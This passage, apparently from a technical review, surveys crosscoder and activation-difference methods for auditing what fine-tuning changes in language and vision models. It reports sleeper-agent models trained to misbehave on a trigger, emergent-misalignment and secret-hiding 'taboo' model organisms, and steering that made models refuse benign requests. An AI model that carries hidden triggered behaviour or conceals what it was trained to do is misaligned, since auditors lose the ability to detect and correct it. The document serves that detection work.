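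Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and lasted for over 60% of the snapshots. Around the same step, the directions of most features turned by nearly 90 degrees. The crosscoder has a separate decoder for every snapshot, so it could follow features through this turn, unlike a dictionary that assigns each feature one fixed direction.

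Earlier research gives a partial check on these results. Induction, in which a model continues a sequence it has already seen, depends on components that identify the previous token, so previous-token features should appear first. In the crosscoder, most of them appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction features appeared between 10,000 and 100,000. Across 100 sampled features, those that a language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

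Ge and colleagues also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. In one task, the model had to choose the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features marking the phrase between the noun and the verb. On this task and two others, removing a few tens of features disrupted its performance, and keeping only a few tens largely restored it.

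Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured how the causal importance of each feature changed between snapshots. They estimated how much setting a feature to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one. A feature's relative indirect effect at snapshot c is that snapshot's share of the total effect:

$$\text{RelIE}_i^c=\frac{|\text{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'}|\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

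Unlike the relative decoder norm, this depends on how the rest of the model uses the feature.

Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from near chance after 128 million training tokens to above 90% after 4 billion and then levelled off, but its features continued to change. A feature that detected the word "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. At the same points, a feature for nouns derived from verbs had shares of 0, 0.18 and 0.82. In general, features for particular tokens gave way to features for broader grammatical categories. BLOOM, a multilingual model, began with separate features for several languages and later merged many of them, though Arabic and Hindi continued to share fewer features with the other languages.

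This is encouraging for audits because the crosscoder revealed changes that an accuracy test would have missed. But Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, so the effects may not be causal, and interpreting the features required some subjective judgement. Pretraining also changes a model far more than fine-tuning usually does, so this result doesn't show that a crosscoder can find one small, unexpected change.

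### Dictionaries that look for what models share

A crosscoder can include models of different sizes. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on ten layers from each of three models and looked for groups of layers that shared features. The early layers of all three models formed one group, and the late layers formed another. The middle layers of the smallest model formed a separate group from those of the two larger models, which suggests that larger models develop new kinds of features in their middle layers.

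Other joint dictionaries mainly aim to find common features. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, choose one model i at random for each batch of training data and encode only its activations. They then use the resulting code to reconstruct the activations of every model j:

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W^i(x^i-b^i)\big),\qquad \hat{x}^j=D^jz\quad\text{for every } j$$

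TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. A crosscoder's encoder takes input from all the models at once, so its code can include information found in only one of them. Here the code comes from one model and has to predict the others, which favours concepts the models share. The method has no penalty to encourage exclusive features.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a dictionary of 6,144 features on the last layers of three vision models: DinoV2, SigLIP and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet pictures. A code from any of the models could partly reconstruct the activations of the others. They measured how evenly the models used each feature by calculating the entropy of its activations across the models, which is 1 if all three activate it equally often and 0 if only one does. More than 1,000 features had an entropy of about 1. The distribution had a second peak near 0.6,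 close to the value of 0.63 for a feature that two models activate equally often and the third never activates.

Two models can activate a feature equally often but on different pictures, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often all three models activated it on the same part of the same picture. For about the hundred most important features, this happened 50% to 80% of the times a given model activated the feature.

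Features that all three models activated together more often also tended to be more important for reconstruction. The correlation was 0.63, rising to 0.89 among features with at least 1,000 joint activations. Some of this correlation follows from the definitions, because a feature that is active more often has more opportunities for joint activation and also a higher average strength, which the importance measure uses.

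Only 23% to 38% of the universal features closely matched a feature in an autoencoder trained on one of the models alone. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But even autoencoders trained separately on the same model often learn different features, so the low overlap is weak evidence for their suggestion.

A few features were active almost only in DinoV2, including ones for converging perspective lines and tilted scenes. Ferrando and colleagues later seemed to find the perspective features in Gemma 3 as well.

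### Requiring the models to use the same features

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) forces the models more directly to use the same features. Each model calculates a strength for every feature. SPARC adds these strengths across the models and selects the k features with the largest totals. Every model then uses those features, but with its own strengths. SPARC is also trained to reconstruct each model's activations from the other models' feature strengths.

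The SPARC paper tested its method on DINO and on CLIP's image and text encoders, using captioned photographs. For each feature, it took the 50 examples that activated the feature most in each model and measured how much their labels overlapped. The average overlap was 0.80, compared with 0.22 for a universal sparse autoencoder. It fell to 0.26 without the shared selection and to 0.73 without the requirement to reconstruct other models' activations.

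The shared selection ensures part of this agreement. No feature in SPARC's final version was active in only some of the models, whereas 51% of the universal autoencoder's features were. An auditor could not treat SPARC's lack of such features as evidence that the models share all their concepts, because the method largely rules such features out.

Ognev and colleagues tested several methods with each model having to select its own features. They used four language models with about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers used only positions where all four had read the same text. On Gemma 3, SPARC explained 63% of the variance when all the models selected features together, but only 25% when Gemma selected them alone.

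The paper's method, SharedSAE, rescales each model's strengths before adding them up, so that no model dominates the selection. In half of the training steps, it uses only one randomly chosen model to select the features for all four. The table gives averages over the four models, with SharedSAE and SPARC using one model at a time to select features. "Performance recovered" is 1 if a language model predicts text as well from the reconstructed activations as from the originals, and 0 if it does no better than with average activations.

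| Dictionary | Variance explained | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoder for each model | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SharedSAE | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| SPARC | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Crosscoder | 0.57 | 0.88 |

SharedSAE therefore lost little by using one dictionary for four models. Feature descriptions also transferred well. In one test, a single description fitted all four models for 88 of 90 selected features. But scores for how a feature affected the output correlated only moderately between models (0.48 on average).

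### Separating shared and private features

An auditor needs the differences as well as the common features. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, learn both in one system. They project each model's activations to vectors of the same length, encode them all with one encoder, and reconstruct them as

$$\hat{x}^i=D^{\text{shared}}(g\odot z^i)+D^{i}\big((1-g)\odot z^i\big)$$

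Here $g$ contains a learned number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. A feature uses a dictionary shared by all the models when its entry in $g$ is near 1, and one private to model i when its entry is near 0.

For ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the shared dictionary alone explained 54% of the variance, and adding the private dictionaries raised this to 60%. A separate autoencoder for each model explained 71%. Zhu and Luo compare the 54% with 20% for a universal sparse autoencoder and 41% for SPARC. The comparison is uneven because the 20% and 41% measure how well one model's code reconstructs another model's activations, while the 54% measures how well each model's code reconstructs its own activations.

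They then froze the encoder, the gate and the shared dictionary and added CLIP, which had not been used in training. For CLIP, they trained only a linear input map and a private dictionary. The shared dictionary explained about 50% of CLIP's variance, and the full system explained 83%. The private dictionary added much more for CLIP than for the original models, perhaps because the shared dictionary could no longer adapt.

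Zhu and Luo acknowledge that the split between shared and private features is sensitive to a setting that must be tuned by trial and error. The size of the private dictionary's contribution therefore does not directly measure how much two models differ. They tested only vision models, and none was a fine-tuned version of another.

To test a fine-tuned model, Ognev and colleagues froze SharedSAE's dictionary, which they had trained only on base models, and fitted a new encoder and decoder for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The reconstruction was as good as that of an autoencoder trained specifically on the Instruct model (1.006 times the variance explained). This suggests that the base models' features can describe most of what the fine-tuned model represents, at least on ordinary text. But the procedure cannot add features, so a new concept must either use an existing feature or end up in the reconstruction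 error. If the concept were as rare as the trigger in the earlier example, the variance explained would hardly change.

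## Testing whether a feature belongs to only one model

Auditors are most interested in features exclusive to the fine-tuned model, because these may represent something that fine-tuning added. In a crosscoder, a feature counts as exclusive to one model if its decoder vector for the other model is near zero. This is only indirect evidence, because training the crosscoder can push the base model's decoder vector to zero even when the base model represents the concept. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways this happens and introduces a test for both.

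### Complete shrinkage

The penalty in the original crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues, known as an L1 penalty, makes every decoder vector shorter than it should be. Take a feature whose strength is fixed at 1, and let $s$ be the true size of its contribution to one model's activations. For that model, training chooses the decoder length $d$ that minimises

$$(s-d)^2+\lambda d$$

With λ = 0.4, the best length is $s-0.2$, or zero if $s$ is below 0.2. Suppose the concept contributes 0.15 in the base model and 0.5 in the fine-tuned one.

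| Model | True size | Learned decoder length |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.15 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The relative decoder norm R is 0, so an auditor would wrongly count the feature as new, when fine-tuning only made an existing concept about three times as strong. The true sizes would have given an R of 0.23, which is too high for the feature to count as exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues call this error complete shrinkage. The base model's 0.15 ends up in the crosscoder's reconstruction error, where auditors don't look for features.

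### Latent decoupling

The other error, latent decoupling, arises because the L1 penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive ones. This matters most when fine-tuning changes the contexts in which a model uses a concept. Suppose both models represent "apology" with the same direction. Of 100 tokens, 80 activate it in both models, 10 only in the base model and 10 only in the fine-tuned one. An accurate dictionary would have a shared feature for the 80 tokens and an exclusive feature for each group of 10. But two exclusive features, each active on 90 tokens, reconstruct the activations equally well.

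| Dictionary | Features needed | L1 penalty | Times a feature is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature, two exclusive | 3 | 80 × 2 + 10 + 10 = 180 | 100 |
| Two exclusive features | 2 | 90 + 90 = 180 | 180 |

The two dictionaries have equal penalties, and the less accurate one uses one fewer feature. An auditor who used it would find an "apology" feature that appears exclusive to the fine-tuned model, although the base model represents the concept identically on 80 of the 90 tokens where the feature is active.

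Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of nearly identical features in a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each pair had one feature exclusive to each model, and the two features pointed in almost the same direction (cosine above 0.9). In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts. These pairs may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept, but not a new concept.

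### Latent scaling

To test a feature that appears to be exclusive to the chat model, Minder and colleagues take its decoder vector from that model and ask how much of it the base model's activations contain. They look for the multiple β of the feature that best fits the activations $h(x_i)$ over many tokens:

$$\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i\|\beta f(x_i)\,d-h(x_i)\|^2=\frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\,\big(d\cdot h(x_i)\big)}{\|d\|^2\sum_i f(x_i)^2}$$

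Here $f(x_i)$ is the feature's strength on token $i$ and $d$ is its decoder vector in the chat model. They compute β for both models and take the ratio

$$\nu=\frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it to the same degree. In the shrinkage example, $\beta^{\text{base}}$ is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5 and $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is 0.5/0.3 = 1.67, so ν is 0.3. In the apology example, ν is 80/90 = 0.89. The decoder norm suggested that both features were entirely new.

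If a feature is either on or off, β is proportional to the strength of the concept in the model multiplied by how often the concept is present when the feature is active. A ratio of 0.5 can therefore mean that the base model represents the concept at half strength whenever the feature is active, or at full strength half of those times. The ratio shows that the models share something, but not how the use of the concept has changed.

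To distinguish shrinkage from decoupling, the researchers apply the same formula separately to the reconstruction and the reconstruction error. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, where other features represent it. They accept a feature as specific to the chat model if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. These cut-offs are conventions, and the second is fairly lenient.

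### Limiting the number of active features

Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK in place of the L1 penalty. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK ranks every feature on every token by

$$f_i(x)\,\big(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\big)$$

and keeps only the n × k highest values. Each token therefore has k active features on average, but a complicated token can have more. Since no penalty applies to the length of a decoder vector, there is no longer a direct pressure to shrink it to zero. Decoupling also becomes expensive, because it uses up more of the limited activations (180 instead of 100 in the apology example). The accurate dictionary still needs an extra feature, though, so a crowded dictionary may not have room for it.

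They compared the two kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of the Gemma models. Each had 73,728 features, of which about 100 were active per token, and learned from web text and chats. To classify features they used

$$\Delta=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

and called a feature "chat-only" if Δ was at least 0.9. At that threshold, the base decoder vector is one fifth as long as the chat one, which corresponds to an R of 0.17. This is a looser standard than the 0.05 that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used, so the two teams' counts of exclusive features are not directly comparable.

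| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only features (Δ of 0.9 or more) | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only features (Δ of 0.1 or less) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared features (Δ from 0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only features with ν above 0.6 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Features with a scaling ratio below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |

Two thirds of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features were therefore substantially present in the base model. The BatchTopK crosscoder had far fewer chat-only features by the norm threshold, but latent scaling confirmed many more. At least 167 of its 301 low-ratio features fell short of the norm threshold, so an auditor who relied on the threshold alone would have missed them. The chat model has larger activations overall, which raises Δ even for shared features and may partly explain why there were 134 chat-only features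 and only 5 base-only ones.

Minder and colleagues applied latent scaling to a crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had independently trained on the same two models. They again found signs of both errors, with even more shrinkage. They also repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. The percentages in the table are the share of exclusive features with ν above 0.6.

| Models compared | Exclusive features, L1 | Exclusive features, BatchTopK |
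|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 (49.5% false) | 97 (13.4% false) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 (58.1% false) | 17 (11.8% false) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 (95.5% false) | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 (98.3% false) | 0 |

The last two rows resemble many real audits, in which a developer has trained an already capable model a little further. BatchTopK reported nothing in those rows, so it made no false reports. The extra training may have created no new concepts, or the crosscoder may have missed them. We can't tell which from this experiment, because nobody knew beforehand whether there were new concepts to find.

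BatchTopK also favors shared features, because they help reconstruct both models' activations. The researchers tried to remove this bias by selecting active features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and no more features passed latent scaling than before.

### Patching features into the base model

A feature can be truly specific to the chat model and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation, added a set S of features as the chat model's decoder writes them, and ran the result through the chat model's later layers:

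$$h_S(x)=h^{\text{base}}(x)+\sum_{j\in S}f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They then measured how far the next-token probabilities were from those of the unmodified chat model, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The test covered 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. With no features added, the gap was more than three times as large over the first nine tokens tested as over whole answers. (The researchers left out the very first token of each answer.)

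When the researchers replaced the base model's whole reconstruction with the chat model's but kept the base model's reconstruction error, the gap shrank by 59% over all tokens and by 78% over the first nine. The two kinds of crosscoder captured about the same amount of the behavioural difference, but only the BatchTopK crosscoder's decoder norms showed which features caused it. The researchers took its 3,176 features with the highest Δ and split them in half by rank. Over the first nine tokens, the top half reduced the gap by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the features with the highest Δ reduced the gap no more than those with the lowest, though ranking them by latent scaling instead worked almost as well as BatchTopK.

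This is good evidence that the norm is informative under BatchTopK. However, the top half contained 1,588 features, most of which would not count as exclusive under the 0.9 threshold, so the result does not mean that the 134 chat-only features explain half the difference between the models.

The features also missed much of the behavioural difference between the models. In another test, the researchers kept the base model's reconstruction and swapped in only the chat model's reconstruction error, the part that the crosscoders failed to describe. Over whole answers, this reduced the gap slightly more than swapping in all the features had, but over the first nine tokens it did much worse. The crosscoders therefore captured how the chat model begins an answer. Over a full answer, at least as much of the difference lay in the error, so an auditor could read every feature and still miss it.

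Much of the effect also depends on the chat template, the special tokens that mark where the user's message and the model's answer begin and end. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on these tokens. When the researchers used the chat model's activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, the gap closed as much as, or slightly more than, it had with the top half of the features. This could mean that the chat model gathers information about the request at these tokens and uses it to shape its answer. Or some features may look exclusive only because the template was rare in the base model's training data.

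But many of the 134 features had clear meanings beyond formatting. One was strongly active when a user asked Gemma "When were you scared?" and much less active for "When are people scared?". Others responded to false statements by the user, requests for a summary, or questions the model lacked the information to answer. Several concerned refusals. A feature for dangerous instructions was active on a question about building a bomb but not on an insult to French people, while a feature for stereotypes showed the reverse.

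The researchers steered the chat model with each of these two features while asking how to make cheese. With the feature for dangerous instructions, the model declined, saying that cheese-making requires special knowledge and safety precautions. With the feature for stereotypes, it warned against reducing people to stereotypes. Both times it then gave some information about making cheese, so the features influenced the opening of the answer more than the final outcome.

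Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an older one that is now active in different situations. They also studied only middle layers of fairly small models. They looked mainly at chat-only features, although the shared features may also have changed in important ways.

### Exclusive features with mixed meanings

Even a feature that passes these tests may be hard to interpret. A crosscoder's dictionary holds a limited number of features, so an exclusive feature often has to represent several unrelated concepts to be included. BatchTopK does not remove this pressure. In the Gemma experiment, exclusive features were often more active than shared ones in both kinds of crosscoder.

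Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to relieve the pressure by reserving some features for what the models share. In these designated shared features, the set S, both models must use the same decoder vector, and the penalty is much lower. All other features, the set F, work as before:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_m\|x^m-\hat{x}^m\|^2+\lambda_S\sum_{i\in S}f_i\|d_i\|+\lambda_F\sum_{i\in F}f_i\big(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\big)$$

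They reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features and set $\lambda_S$ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_F$. The penalty also counts the common decoder vector only once, so a designated feature with a decoder vector of length 1 incurs a penalty 10 to 20 times smaller than an ordinary shared feature of the same strength. The designated features can then be active very often and represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves more of the ordinary features to represent differences.

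The method worked on small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. Exclusive features became less active, and most now had a single meaning. When the researchers compared a base model with a version trained only to be helpful, most of the exclusive features concerned tool use or chatbot behaviour. They also compared the helpful model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave on a trigger, and about 90% of the exclusive features matched the planted behaviour.

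The researchers did not fully explain why the two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features. They had suspected that chat transcripts in the crosscoder's training data were the cause, but removing them reduced the number of exclusive features by only about 20% for each model. They also left open whether the features reflect differences in how the models process information or only more superficial differences in representation.

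### Comparing models with different architectures

A new model often has its own design and training data rather than being a fine-tuned version of the old one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applies crosscoders to two such pairs. One is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and the other is OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen3. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) uses BatchTopK crosscoders to compare small ordinary transformers and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

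A crosscoder needs pairs of activations for the same text, but different models split text into different tokens. One model might keep "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken wrote a program that moves through both sequences together. If the next tokens don't match, it adds tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until they do. It then pairs the activations at the last token on each side. In this example, those tokens are "1989" and "9", because by then both models have processed the whole number. The program aligned over 99% of 1,000 sample texts for each pair of models. Most failures were chats with unusual quotation marks, emoji or other special characters.

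Their main change to the crosscoder was to fix in advance which features could be exclusive. A dedicated feature crosscoder divides its dictionary into a shared set S and an exclusive set for each model, $E_A$ and $E_B$. Each model can use only the shared features and its own:

$$\hat{x}^A=\sum_{i\in S\cup E_A}f_i\,d_i^A,\qquad \hat{x}^B=\sum_{i\in S\cup E_B}f_i\,d_i^B$$

The error in model B doesn't affect features in $E_A$, so training doesn't push them to be useful to both models. In the main experiments, 5% of the 131,072 features were exclusive to each model and 90% were shared. The division didn't noticeably harm general performance. The crosscoder explained 81.7% of the variance, the same as a standard BatchTopK crosscoder.

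Because of this division, an exclusive feature in a dedicated feature crosscoder has a decoder vector of exactly zero for the other model by design, whereas a near-zero vector in a standard crosscoder is a result of training, however unreliable. If a researcher compared a model with an identical copy of itself, the dictionary would still contain about 13,000 exclusive features, and training could fill them with ordinary concepts that didn't fit into the shared set. Researchers therefore need other ways to test whether a feature belongs to only one model.

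### A test with known answers

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tried the method on synthetic activations. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. The two models shared 95% of the concepts, and each had about 2.5% that the other lacked. They applied a random linear transformation and shift to the second model's concepts to imitate a difference in architecture. They also made some concepts rarer than others and let some tend to occur together. They counted a concept as recovered if one of the crosscoder's decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction.

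The dedicated feature crosscoder recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than did a standard crosscoder or a version with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than concepts to learn, as is probably the case for real language models. All three crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with dedicated features.

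However, the dedicated feature crosscoder usually produced more false positives. Some were concepts shared by both models that it had placed in an exclusive set, and others matched no real concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good trade-off for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than flagging a harmless one. That depends on how many flagged features a person has to check and whether there is a reliable test for them.

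### Scoring exclusivity by steering

Their test for real models does not rely on the crosscoder's own alignment. They trained a separate stitching map between the two models and used it to translate a feature's decoder vector. Then they steered the first model with the original vector and the second with the translated one, using ten steering strengths and open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?". Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects on a scale from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a score of 5 means the feature's effect did not transfer at all.

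The researchers sampled 500 features of each kind from the comparison of Llama and Qwen, and kept those that were interpretable and had a clear effect when used for steering. Features in the exclusive sets tended to score 5. For the standard crosscoder, they used the 500 features with the most extreme norms for each model, and many more of these scored 1. Shared features scored almost the same in both dictionaries, which suggests the difference was not just due to one crosscoder having better features overall.

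But a high score can also result from a failed translation. In one of the paper's examples, steering Llama with its feature for floating islands made the model describe itself as a floating island resort. Steering Qwen with the translated vector produced repetitive text about "the user", so the feature received the highest exclusivity score. Qwen probably does have some representation of floating islands. The stitching map may have been inaccurate for this direction, or Qwen may represent the concept in a way that one direction cannot capture.

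A random sample of features with the top exclusivity score also suggests that the score can be wrong. The features supposedly exclusive to Llama included hiking trails, severe winter weather and practical travel advice, while those for Qwen included leap-year calculations, dowries and instructions for installing software on Linux. Both models can presumably discuss all of these topics.

The researchers also checked the shared features, because a feature can only be called exclusive if the dictionary has properly aligned what the models have in common. They started with directions, found without the crosscoder, that made Llama evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. They expressed each direction in terms of the ten most similar shared features, then used those features' Qwen decoder vectors to rebuild it in Qwen. Steering Qwen with the rebuilt directions produced similar behaviour in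 the examples shown. This is encouraging, though none of the original directions closely matched a single feature (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38).

### Political and copyright features

One feature exclusive to Qwen concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Strengthening the feature made Qwen defend the government's actions, and weakening it made Qwen give a more truthful account. Narrower features concerned Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese loans to developing countries. In Llama, the researchers found a feature for American exceptionalism, which made the model describe the United States as superior to other countries.

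They tested the two broad features on 30 prompts each. Steering had a strong effect in the model each feature belonged to and almost none in the other. The effects were also tied to particular countries. Even when the prompts concerned other nations, steering made Qwen talk about the Communist Party and Llama about American greatness, so the features did not simply represent propaganda or national pride in general.

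In GPT-OSS, one exclusive feature made the model identify itself as ChatGPT and another controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening the copyright feature made the model refuse to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the model from refusing to reproduce song lyrics or passages from novels, but the model usually made up the text. The DeepSeek model again had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. This is only a partial replication, since DeepSeek built the model on Qwen3.

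The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can reveal something unexpected. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to look for the political features, but they did not know beforehand that the two models differed on copyright.

These successes are a small fraction of the features the crosscoder assigned to only one model. Of the 6,553 features reserved for each model, 5,129 were active and interpretable in Qwen and 4,133 in Llama. Claude flagged 251 of the Qwen features and 351 of the Llama features as potentially relevant to safety or ideology, and nearly all of these concerned general matters such as violence, hacking or sexual content. Many came in pairs. For example, Qwen and Llama each had an exclusive feature for hacking instructions, although both models refused such requests in similar ways. The pairs resemble latent decoupling, except that here dividing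 the dictionary can split one concept into two features even without an L1 penalty.

Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive features do not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. They recommend the method as a first screening, followed by steering and other tests. They also stress that a representation can be exclusive to one model even when both models have the concept. Llama, for example, can contain information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a direction that works like Qwen's. An auditor who finds no matching feature in the old model therefore cannot conclude that it lacked the knowledge or ability.

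### How stable the findings are

The features that a crosscoder finds depend partly on chance. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the 5% version for Llama and Qwen three times from different random starts. They also trained one version with 1% of the features reserved for each model and one with 3%. Their paper reports how often each finding reappeared across the three 5% runs, which measures the effect of the random start. It also gives a count across all five runs, which mixes that effect with the effect of changing the number of reserved features.

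| Feature | Three runs of the 5% version | All five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese loans to developing countries | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong's political status | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan's political status | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Origins of Covid-19 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

If a single run has a two-in-three chance of finding a feature, an auditor who trains one crosscoder will miss it a third of the time, while one who trains three will miss it about 1 time in 27. These probabilities are very rough, but they are a good reason not to rely on one run. Larger exclusive sets also seem to help find narrow features, since the 1% version found only the two broad ones.

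Even the consistent results involve some judgement about what counts as the same feature. In one run, the feature counted as alignment with the Chinese Communist Party responded to Chinese human rights issues and political dissent. In another, the feature counted as the same one was described as covering authoritarian governments in general, especially communist ones. The standard crosscoder also found a similarly broad feature, but 1,897 others had more extreme norms, so an auditor who started with the most extreme might never have reached it.

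### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

In preliminary experiments using dedicated features to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", similar features that appear as exclusive to each version. They connect this with the symmetry that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had observed, and leave a full explanation to future work. One likely cause is that the exclusive sets are far larger than the real difference between the two versions, which already share most of their coordinates. If fine-tuning added ten concepts and each version has 6,553 dedicated features, training will use almost all of those features for something that both versions represent.

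Kassem and colleagues report that BatchTopK, designated shared features and dedicated features all fail to reliably isolate the change in models fine-tuned for one narrow behaviour. They attribute this to training the crosscoder to reconstruct both models' activations. A narrow behaviour may alter the activations only slightly and on few tokens, so representing it hardly reduces the total error, and the crosscoder uses its limited feature activations to represent what the models share.

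## Subtracting the base model from the fine-tuned model

To keep what two models share from crowding out a small change, a researcher can run both on the same text and subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's:

$$\delta(x)=h^{\text{ft}}(x)-h^{\text{base}}(x)$$

Anything the two models encode identically cancels out, so whatever tool the researcher uses next only has to describe the rest.

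### Why the models need a common origin

Subtraction gives a meaningless result for separately trained models because their coordinates usually differ, as with the (−1, 0.41) for "sparrow" in the toy networks. A fine-tuned model starts with the base model's coordinates, but it can drift from them. Suppose fine-tuning rotates an activation vector of length 10 by 5 degrees, and the later layers adjust so that the output stays the same. The difference then has length 2 × 10 × sin 2.5° ≈ 0.87, although the model has learned nothing. A new feature of strength 1 would be hard to distinguish from this drift.

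Averaging over many texts removes the drift only if the drift points in different directions on different texts. If all activations share a large constant component and that component rotates, the same meaningless vector appears in every difference, and averaging doesn't remove it.

An auditor can at least measure how far fine-tuning has moved the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) defines the activation shift as the mean squared difference between the two models' vectors for the same token, divided by the typical spread of the original model's activations across neutral prompts. All vectors are first rescaled to the same length. A shift of 0 means fine-tuning left the activation unchanged, and a shift of 1 means it moved the activation about as far as the original model's activations typically spread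 across neutral prompts. A high value is a reason to distrust subtraction, but the measure can't distinguish harmless drift from a real change, and the rescaling hides changes in a vector's length.

### The average difference on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest version of the idea in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They took 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning, computed the difference in activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each, and averaged it across samples at each position. They call the method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

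The researchers turned each average into words in two ways. The logit lens converts the vector directly into scores for tokens. Patchscope inserts the vector into a run of the fine-tuned model, at the last token of a prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello", "?"), and records which tokens the model predicts next. The result depends on how strongly they scale the vector, so they tried 30 strengths and had a language model pick the one that gave the most coherent set of tokens. They also steered the fine-tuned model while it answered everyday requests, adding the average difference at every token at the highest strength that kept the text coherent.

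The test covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a set of false facts from invented documents. Six had learned to give harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, which also made them misbehave in other areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Six "taboo" models hid a secret word while giving hints about it, and one had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of organism and the model. Steering made a model trained on false baking tips respond to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a "Cake Baking Method".

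Minder and colleagues tested whether such clues help an investigator by giving them to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also question both models. A second agent received only ordinary answers to the same requests and had to rely on questioning the models. A grader that had the correct answer then scored each agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Graded 2 or better | Graded 4 or better |
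|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat access only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

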